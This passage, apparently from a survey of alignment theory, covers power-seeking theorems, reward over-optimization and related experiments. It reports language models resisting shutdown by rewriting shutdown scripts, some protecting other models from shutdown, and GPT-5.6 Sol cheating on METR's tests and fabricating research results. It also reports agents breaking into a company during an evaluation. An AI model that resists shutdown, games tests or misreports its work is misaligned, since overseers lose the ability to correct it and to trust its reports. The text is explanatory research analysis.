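The first term is the squared bias, and incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9. All of that error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but all of it is variance, so its incoherence is 1.

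Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with the open Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its errors were. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy questions, but on hard ones their incoherence stayed about the same or increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove incoherence, and that future failures on long, difficult tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

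Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 3, its incoherence is 25 per cent. A larger model that reduces both to 1 has an incoherence of 50 per cent. The measure also compares answers with the right answer to the task, not with any goal the model might have. A model whose goal was to sabotage a program, and which did so in a different way each time, would score as incoherent.

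The results of these two experiments are compatible, because a system, like a person, can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still make scattered mistakes in a long piece of work. The results also show that "coherence" has several meanings, and that a system can become more coherent in one sense without becoming more so in another. Anyone stating a theorem that assumes coherent agents therefore has to specify which sense they mean.

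### Must a capable agent have a model of the world?

Engineers had long disagreed about whether an agent needs an internal model of its environment or can instead learn good responses directly. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be ideal, and the researchers tested it on a system they could examine completely.

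They assume an environment with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and a route from every state to every other. The agent sees the state and accepts goals from outside. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

In the proof, an observer gives the agent a choice of two goals. Suppose a certain action in a certain state leads to a particular result 30 per cent of the time. The agent can aim to get that result at most k times in 100 attempts, or more than k times, and its first move shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. An optimal agent switches at about 30, so the observer can infer the probability. Even an agent that is only guaranteed half the best possible chance of success must choose "more than k" for every k up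 to 27 and "at most k" from 32 upwards, so the observer can still infer the probability to within a few percentage points. By repeating this for every state and action, the observer can reconstruct the agent's whole model, and longer goals make the reconstruction more accurate. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises only for its next step need not have such a model.

The experiment used a version of this procedure to recover transition probabilities from agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The reconstruction became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. It worked even though the agents broke the theorem's condition by failing completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. This is evidence that the theorem's conclusion holds when its premise is only roughly true, and logical induction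 lacks evidence of this kind.

The environment was tiny, though, and the agents could see all of it. A language model's environment is neither finite in any useful sense nor fully visible to it, so the experiment did not test whether anyone can recover a world model from a language model. The theorem also concerns the information that an agent's choices reveal, not where or in what form a network stores it. A further difficulty for alignment is that the procedure works only if the agent pursues whatever goal the observer gives it. An agent that secretly had a different goal could choose its bets to mislead the observer, and the theorem provides no way to detect this.

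## Theorems that optimal agents seek power

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences could still want almost anything, including its own shutdown. Bostrom makes this point in his orthogonality thesis. He also argued in 2012 that agents with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Stephen Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π and one that wants to make paperclips will both get further if nobody turns them off. Critics, including LeCun, replied that people who worried about this were projecting human instincts onto machines.

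In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace these intuitive arguments with a theorem. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The debate since then has been about what the theorem implies for real AI systems, and Turner now warns against reading too much into it.

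### The hub and the dead end

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, simple mathematical models of an agent in a world. As in Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models, there are finitely many states and the agent can see which one it is in. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with each reward multiplied by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay.

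Suppose an agent has two actions. One takes it to an end state, A, where it stays forever. The other takes it to a hub, from which it can reach any of three other end states, B, C or D. We draw the rewards of the four end states independently from one continuous distribution and give every other state a reward of zero. An agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward should go to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going to the hub is optimal with probability 3/4.

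Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward of s itself. If the rewards in the example are uniform between 0 and 1, A has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hub has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

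The action that leads to more power is not always the optimal one. If the agent discounts future rewards, the extra step through the hub reduces the value of the rewards beyond it. With uniform rewards, the hub is optimal with probability 3γ/4, which is 67.5 per cent when γ is 0.9. When γ is below 2/3, A is more often the better choice, although the hub still has more POWER. Turner and colleagues give their own example, in which the more powerful state is a detour and heading for it is optimal only a third of the time.

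Shutdown resembles A because a switched-off machine can do nothing more. Modellers therefore usually represent it as a single end state with no way out. The theorem implies that most reward functions lead an agent to avoid shutdown if it maximizes its average reward and could settle in other states instead. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into a nearby ghost ends the game at once, while going the other way keeps thousands of outcomes reachable. Avoiding the ghost is thus optimal for most reward functions, though few of them resemble the game's real score. Turner and his co-authors concluded that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

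### What "most reward functions" means

"Most" refers here to a count, not a probability. We start with any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its values to the states. If the end states in the example have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and we leave the zeros where they are, there are 24 arrangements. Six put the 4 on A and 18 put it beyond the hub. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which every arrangement has one ballot. One action beats another for most reward functions if it gets at least as many ballots, whichever values we start with.

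Designers don't choose among these arrangements at random. A developer who wants a machine to stop when it has finished will give A the highest reward, and an optimal agent will then always go to A. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice, but responds that even a designer who tries to avoid bad incentives may find it hard to write a reward function without them. The theorem doesn't show this, though it may well be true.

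The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the machine can display any of ten messages as it shuts down, and we treat these as ten end states with separate rewards. Only three of the 13 end states are now beyond the hub, so the agent goes to the hub with probability 3/13. In a realistic environment there are presumably far more ways for a machine to be running than to be off, which makes the conclusion about shutdown plausible. But somebody has to make that judgement about the environment before applying the theorem.

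### Turner's second thoughts

To apply these theorems to a trained network, we must assume that it behaves like an optimal policy for a reward function drawn in this even-handed way. But training rarely produces an optimal policy, and designers choose rewards deliberately.

Turner raised a further difficulty in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it, but the network does not necessarily learn to seek reward. Some theorems do guarantee that a learner will reach an optimal policy, for example if it keeps a table of value estimates for every state and updates them repeatedly. Turner argues that if such guarantees held for people, your own learning algorithm could force you to become a drug addict.

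He says his paper on optimal policies "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target, and he considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He hesitated to announce a more general version of the result because he thought the usual worries about utility maximization were subtly misguided and that sharing it would make things worse. He still likes the theorems, but he has added disclaimers to the first paper. Its conclusion already included the caveats that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. One reader complained that the title could give people the opposite impression.

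### Attempts to repair the bridge

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more general version that doesn't require the agent to be optimal. A decision procedure takes some setting as input, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from A to the hub if, whenever a setting makes it choose A, some rearrangement of that setting makes it choose the hub. Suppose n different rearrangements do this, and no two of the resulting settings coincide. Then for every setting that leads to A, at least n lead to the hub, so the hub's share is at least n/(n + 1). In the example, we can swap A's reward with that of B, C or D, so n is 3 and the share is again 3/4.

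Many kinds of agent meet this condition, including some that learn by trial and error and some that settle for a good enough result. A procedure that ignores its reward function and picks one of the four end states at random, with equal odds, also meets it, because it picks B, C or D three times out of four. This generality is a mathematical strength, but it means an agent can "tend to seek power" in the theorem's sense without having any motives. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always picks A regardless of its settings.

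Whether a training method is retargetable depends partly on how capable it is. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items and avoids traps. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning system, wasn't good enough at exploring to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the items could have made it leave. A better explorer would stay for the key in the first room if keys carried more reward, and would leave to get a sword if swords did. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable methods will generally be more retargetable and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power. Training the same network many times with the rewards rearranged could test this, but their analysis of the game is theoretical.

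Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for designers choosing rewards on purpose. They assume that the agent learns a goal during training that makes everything it did in training optimal. Training then doesn't determine how the agent values states it never visited. In the game CoinRun, for instance, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

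Their proof puts the trained agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and it can reach no state that occurred in training:

1. Rearranging the rewards of these unfamiliar states doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training.
2. Take a goal for which shutdown is the best choice, and swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can visit repeatedly.
3. The agent would collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward of the other state again and again, so it now avoids shutdown.
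4. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

With 99 such states, the share is at least 99 per cent. When γ is 0.9, a state counts towards n if the agent can reach it within 22 steps and then stay there.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions plainly. One is that rewards are never negative, since an agent might otherwise prefer shutdown as a way to end its losses. The most questionable is that training picks a goal at random. They have narrowed the choice to goals that agree with the training, but they still need it to be random.

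CoinRun is some evidence against this assumption. A goal drawn at random would give unrelated rewards to the unfamiliar states, and the agent would head for whichever states happened to have the best rewards. The real agent went to the end of the level, a simple extension of what it had done before. Wilson's explanation of why networks generalize, that they have a soft preference for simple solutions, supports the same conclusion. To predict whether a trained agent will resist shutdown, we would need to know what the simple extensions of its training imply about shutdown, which we can't learn by counting goals.

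### Gallow's objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires sampled at random from all possible desires. In one of his cases, a different prize is offered each day for many days, and Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. On the first day she will very probably wait, for the same reason that the agent in the earlier example usually goes to the hub. So Gallow agrees that an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that allow for more choices later.

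He denies that this is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Far more of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette than with the safe option, so a Sia with random desires is much more likely to play.

Gallow also objects that many formal treatments, including the one by Turner and colleagues, let an agent care about outcomes but not about how it achieves them. If Sia loves calculating digits of π, she may not want to stop in order to disempower humanity. He proves that in a one-off choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. If she can also care about the actions themselves, each of three actions has at least a 25 per cent chance of being the best. The bias towards the hub appears only when further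 choices follow.

Even where there is a bias, it may be small. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either. And something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far the theorems bear on the risk of an existential catastrophe, and Thorstad has also treated the claim that power is useful as separate from the claim that agents will pursue it.

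*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favorable to instrumental convergence but finds that the idea has limited predictive value. In many situations, no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so knowing that agents seek power does not help predict which option the agent will choose. The prediction is more useful when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If that is right, nobody can safely set up experiments in the situations where the theory is most informative.

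### Language models that interfere with shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, began testing whether language models would let people turn them off. A model worked through a series of simple problems on a computer that it controlled by typing commands, one of which fetched the next problem. Partway through, a message warned the model that the next use of this command would run a shutdown script. The model could accept this or interfere, for example by rewriting the script. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model answered more of the problems anyway, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains.

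In an early set of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script 79 times when its instructions did not tell it to accept shutdown. When the instructions told it to accept shutdown, it sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

Palisade then expanded the experiment to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, which Schlatter and colleagues describe in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. The highest rate was 97 per cent, even with an explicit instruction not to interfere. But rates varied greatly between models and with small changes to the prompt. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, than in the user's message. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets one model aside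 and suggests that most of the results for the other twelve may count as evidence against widespread resistance.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the cause by analysing the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out before acting. The model took finishing the problems to be its main goal and disabled the script in a misguided attempt to achieve it. When the prompt stated that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. The team reported that the same clarification also worked on o3 and o4-mini.

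Palisade had also tried stronger wording, with less success. One version of its prompt said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", and OpenAI's reasoning models still often disobeyed. The two groups' prompts differed in their details, which may matter when models are so sensitive to wording. It is also debatable how ambiguous the original instructions were. One commenter compared them to telling someone taking a maths quiz to let go of the pen if anyone tries to take it, an instruction few people would respond to by hiding the pen.

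The two groups' explanations differ less than their results. After talking to Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team, a Palisade researcher wrote that they both attributed the behaviour substantially to something like a drive to complete tasks, not to a general motive to survive. Another participant in the discussion called this narrow instrumental convergence: the model resists shutdown because it would stop the particular task the model has been given. In general instrumental convergence, training would have made the model try to preserve itself whatever its task. The experiments are consistent with the narrow kind alone.

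Outsiders can check the set-up with fairly little effort. In December 2025, a participant in a project sprint run by BlueDot, which offers courses on AI safety, took on rebuilding all of it in a week.

### Why the experiments do not test the theorem

The theorem counts reward functions, such as the 18 arrangements out of 24 that favour the hub. It gives no rate, such as 79 runs out of 100, at which a trained model will resist shutdown. Palisade's runs repeatedly gave a model the same kind of task, so they measured how it behaves with roughly one goal. If a model's only goal is to finish a set of problems, we can see that shutdown halfway through is bad for that goal without knowing what agents with other goals would do.

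A rate of zero would not have refuted the theorem either. Its defenders could say, without contradicting the proof, that the model had one of the minority of goals that favour shutdown, that it was too far from optimal, or that its developers had trained it to obey.

The same behaviour could have other causes. Language models learn from human writing, in which people and fictional machines often fight to stay alive. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models could be reproducing patterns from human data, which may reflect people's instinct to protect other people. They also considered a general aversion to harming other agents. The theorem is about an agent's own options, and saving another model doesn't obviously add to those. If imitation can explain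 why a model protects others, it might also explain some cases in which a model protects itself.

Badly worded instructions are a simpler explanation. A model that follows the wrong one of two conflicting instructions will disable the script even if its only aim is to do as it was told. This explains Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour in Palisade's set-up well. But the experiment did not establish that Gemini has lasting goals of its own, so it remains open what a system with such goals would do.

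To test the bridge assumption, experimenters would have to vary the goal. They could train many copies of one model on different rewards unrelated to shutdown, then give each copy a way to avoid being turned off, without any conflicting instructions. They could compare the share of copies that took it with the n/(n + 1) that Krakovna and Kramar derive. A share far below that would be evidence that training doesn't pick goals at random from those consistent with training. A high share would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned to resist from its original training text. The experimenters would therefore also need to measure how often the model resisted before the extra training.

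## Over-optimization of a proxy reward

The power-seeking theorems describe agents that are already optimal, or at least good at pursuing their goals. Engineers also need to know how a model changes as training pushes it towards higher scores on a proxy reward. At first the model usually gets better at what its designers want, and later it may get worse. Researchers can measure this in existing models, and their measurements and the theorems have each led to corrections in the other.

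Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In its statistical form, the proxy score of an answer is U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the error in the score. An answer may score highly because it is good, because the error is in its favour, or both, so picking the answers with the highest scores also selects for large errors.

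If V and X are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, an answer with score u has an expected true value of

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

When the value and the error have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and the other 2 is error. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, since an answer that scores 6 is worth 3. Whatever the distributions, if the error is independent of the value, choosing by score does at least as well on average as choosing at random.

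### A large model in place of human judges

Chatbot developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a reward model, a network that predicts these preferences. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To find out when this training stops improving the answers, they would need people to judge huge numbers of them at every stage, which is expensive.

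Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true value. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on most of those labels. They could then track the gold reward while optimizing against a proxy.

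They optimized by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

To measure how far optimization had gone, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model P and the original model Q,

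KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the optimized model often gives answers that the original would rarely give. For best-of-n, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward over the original model closely followed

R = d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at d = a/b. The table works this out for the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

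| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these values, picking from about 147 answers works best, and picking from 24 million works no better than taking the first answer.

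Gao and colleagues found this formula by trying several forms and keeping the one that fitted best, rather than by deriving it. But they chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning they fitted R = d(a − b ln d) instead, which cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Even so, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same form fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold reward.

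A model with 6 billion weights started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model close to the original. In these experiments, this penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

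They also pointed out that the fall in gold reward contradicts the simple model of independent, normally distributed error, in which a higher score always means a higher expected value. They attributed the constant a partly to noise of that kind and b mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This reading of the two constants is plausible, but the experiments did not test it separately.

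### What theorists have derived since

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived part of the curve. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the optimizer learns about them only through M comparisons between pairs of answers. Two limits on the average gain follow:

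- If the KL divergence is at most K, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The t that makes this smallest is √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K). This explains why the gain at first grows in proportion to d.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The best of 2M normal draws is about σ√(2 ln 2M) above average, so no amount of optimization can gain more than roughly that.

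They also prove that a good procedure can come within a constant factor of the smaller limit. The practical advice is to let the KL divergence grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting more data raises the second limit very slowly, since going from 600 to 360,000 comparisons multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with error-free labels, a straight line in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, a line in ln M for 99.0 per cent, and a line in M for 57 per cent. The first two fits are too close to confirm the square root. With error-free labels, the evidence for the square root was clearer in the larger proxies.

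The derivation gives a rise and a ceiling but no fall. In the construction that attains the ceiling, the proxy is as accurate as the comparisons allow, so excess optimization is wasted but harmless. A fall requires a proxy that is systematically wrong. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) has a toy model of this, in which one set of weights determines the right answers and another determines the rewards. If the two sets are far enough apart, the error decreases and then increases as the number of sampled answers grows, and the best number can be calculated. Nobody has derived Gao and colleagues' exact formula from assumptions checked in a real reward model.

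### Heavy and light tails

Developers who use a KL penalty hope that the reward model's errors will stay small if the chatbot stays close to its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this approach can fail completely. The result depends on how fast the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−cx) for every positive c. Financial returns are a standard example.

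They prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within that divergence of the original model. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy that stays very close to the original model has almost the same average true value, so nearly all of the extra reward is error.

Suppose the original model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, so its reward exceeds 1,000 once in a billion answers. A new policy gives such answers once in a hundred times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward is higher by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the original is only 0.15. If the threshold is a million instead, the policy needs to exceed it only once in 100,000 answers for the same gain, and the divergence drops to 0.0003. Raising the threshold further can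 bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero without reducing the gain.

This doesn't work with a light tail. If the probability of a reward above t is e^(−t), answers with a reward above 1,000 are so rare that giving them one time in a hundred produces a divergence of about 10. Giving answers with a reward above a million one time in 100,000 also produces a divergence of about 10.

Light-tailed error does no lasting harm if it is independent of the true value. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(U/β), up to a constant. The proxy reward U is the true value V plus the error X, so this factor equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β), and because V and X are independent, the second term has no effect on the distribution of V. Weakening the penalty therefore raises the true value just as it would with a perfect reward, without limit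 if V has no upper limit. The last step of Kwa and colleagues' proof, as printed, seems circular, but this shorter argument works if the tails fall faster than any exponential, as those of a normal distribution do.

Heavy-tailed error is also a danger for methods that don't use a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues considered keeping only the answers that score above some threshold. If the error is independent of the value and has a much heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average value of the answers that pass falls back to the average for all answers. This happens because an answer that passes a very high threshold most likely does so through an enormous error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also proved that the tail of the error determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization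 is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

The heavy-tail theorem implies that a bad policy exists, but not that training would find it. In the example, training would have to find an answer that the original model gives once in a billion attempts. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training, which might still raise the true value.

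### Measuring the tails of real reward models

The theorem depends on an assumption about real reward models, which Kwa and colleagues tested on two open models, one with 1.4 billion weights and one called Starling with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chatbot version of Llama 2. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal, and hence light-tailed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

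Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with the highest possible Starling scores. The best one had a modest score, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to generate it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, whereas the theorem describes large gains in reward with little divergence.

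This test of the theorem's assumption gave evidence that the theorem does not apply to these two models, but it does not show that a KL penalty makes them safe. Kwa and colleagues measured the score U because nobody can observe the error X directly. They think a light-tailed score can contain a heavy-tailed error, though this would be unusual. They could search only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and later reward models may have different tails.

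The reassuring half of the theory also requires the error to be independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. They give an example in which light tails are not enough. The true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every true value, so the proxy is unbiased. But an answer that scores above 10 is far more likely to be mediocre with a large error than to have a true value above 10. However high the score, the true value almost always stays below 1.

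Gao and colleagues' experiment showed over-optimization, which should not have happened if the proxies' error was light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues infer that the error in such models probably depends on the true value, so that answers with large errors also tend to have features people dislike. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too. Their measurement made heavy-tailed error a less likely explanation, at least for the models they tested, and shifted attention to the dependence between error and value, which they did not measure.

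In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Huiming Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore deliberately made the tails heavy by raising the proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the sign. This leaves the order of the answers unchanged but makes the extremes count for much more. At the eighth power, for example, a score of 2 becomes 256 while a score of 1 stays at 1. They then trained a small chatbot with a KL penalty. As it moved away from its starting point, its proxy reward generally kept rising, while its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

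They had better results with a different penalty, the Rényi divergence, which grows much faster when a policy makes a very rare answer common. In the example with probability 1/t³, the two policies with KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 have order-2 Rényi divergences of 11.5 and 18.4, so the penalty now rises instead of falling as the policy aims for rarer answers. The experiment shows that the theorem's mechanism can operate in a real training run when researchers supply the heavy tail, but not that ordinary training produces one.

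Raising the scores to the eighth power would not change which answer best-of-n picks, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, which stays the same. Over-optimization under best-of-n must therefore come from errors that rank bad answers above good ones.

### Choosing among many answers

Interest in best-of-n has grown because developers increasingly spend computation on answering as well as training. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result. They designed a more cautious rule whose performance provably doesn't deteriorate beyond a certain point, however many answers the model writes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which over-optimizing an imperfect reward must eventually reduce the true one, and gives a method for setting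 the amount of selection to avoid this.

The cautious rule reduces the advantage of a very high score. A common rule picks answers with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the score on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.5. Under the cautious rule, the probability is proportional to r itself, so the first answer is only twice as likely to be picked as the second. This protects against inflated scores but wastes information when the reward model is accurate.

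*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared such rules on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the answers. This avoids a weakness of Gao and colleagues' set-up, which used another network's score as the "true" value. As the number of answers increased to 1,024, the proportion of correct answers under best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Under the cautious rule, the proportion did not fall, but it soon stopped rising.

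Hsu and colleagues propose moving between the two rules according to how heavy the tail of the scores is for each prompt, which they found varied widely across 500 prompts. Their scores cannot exceed 1, and by a "heavy tail" they mean that many answers score close to that limit. Kwa and colleagues use the term differently, and in their sense a bounded score never has a heavy tail. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding of light tails.

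### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

The word "hacking" also covers cheating, which is less like a statistical error. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

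The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement, partly because few of its tasks are long. Only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. But the model also cheated outside METR's tests. In its own report on the model, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating on tasks and "fabricating research results".

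The equation U = V + X can describe a successful cheat, with a true value (V) of 0 and an error (X) of 1, but little else in the heavy-tail theory applies. The alarming half of Kwa and colleagues' theorem requires a heavy-tailed error, and a pass-or-fail score is bounded, so it has no heavy tail. The reassuring half requires the error to be independent of the true value, but here the two are completely dependent because the error is present exactly when the true value is missing.

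Suppose a model solves a hard task honestly once in 10,000 attempts and passes by cheating once in 1,000. Selecting the attempts that pass, or training the model on a pass-or-fail reward with a KL penalty, raises the probability of every passing attempt by the same factor, so passing attempts include ten cheats for every honest solution however strong the selection is. On easy tasks honest solutions would outnumber cheats, so cheating should be concentrated on tasks the model can rarely solve honestly. This fits METR's report that discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, though METR did not test this explanation.

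The formal models describe selection among existing answers, each with an error fixed in advance. They leave out how a model finds a flaw, as GPT-5.6 Sol did by gathering information about the tests. Theorists can include this by treating a whole sequence of actions as one answer, as Kwa and colleagues' definitions allow. But Gao and colleagues measured their curve on single replies to prompts, and nobody has shown that it has the same shape for agents that can explore the system that scores them. They warned in 2022 that their scaling laws might break down once models could actively manipulate the proxy, which the models of that time were too weak to do. Such manipulation had become a realistic possibility by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

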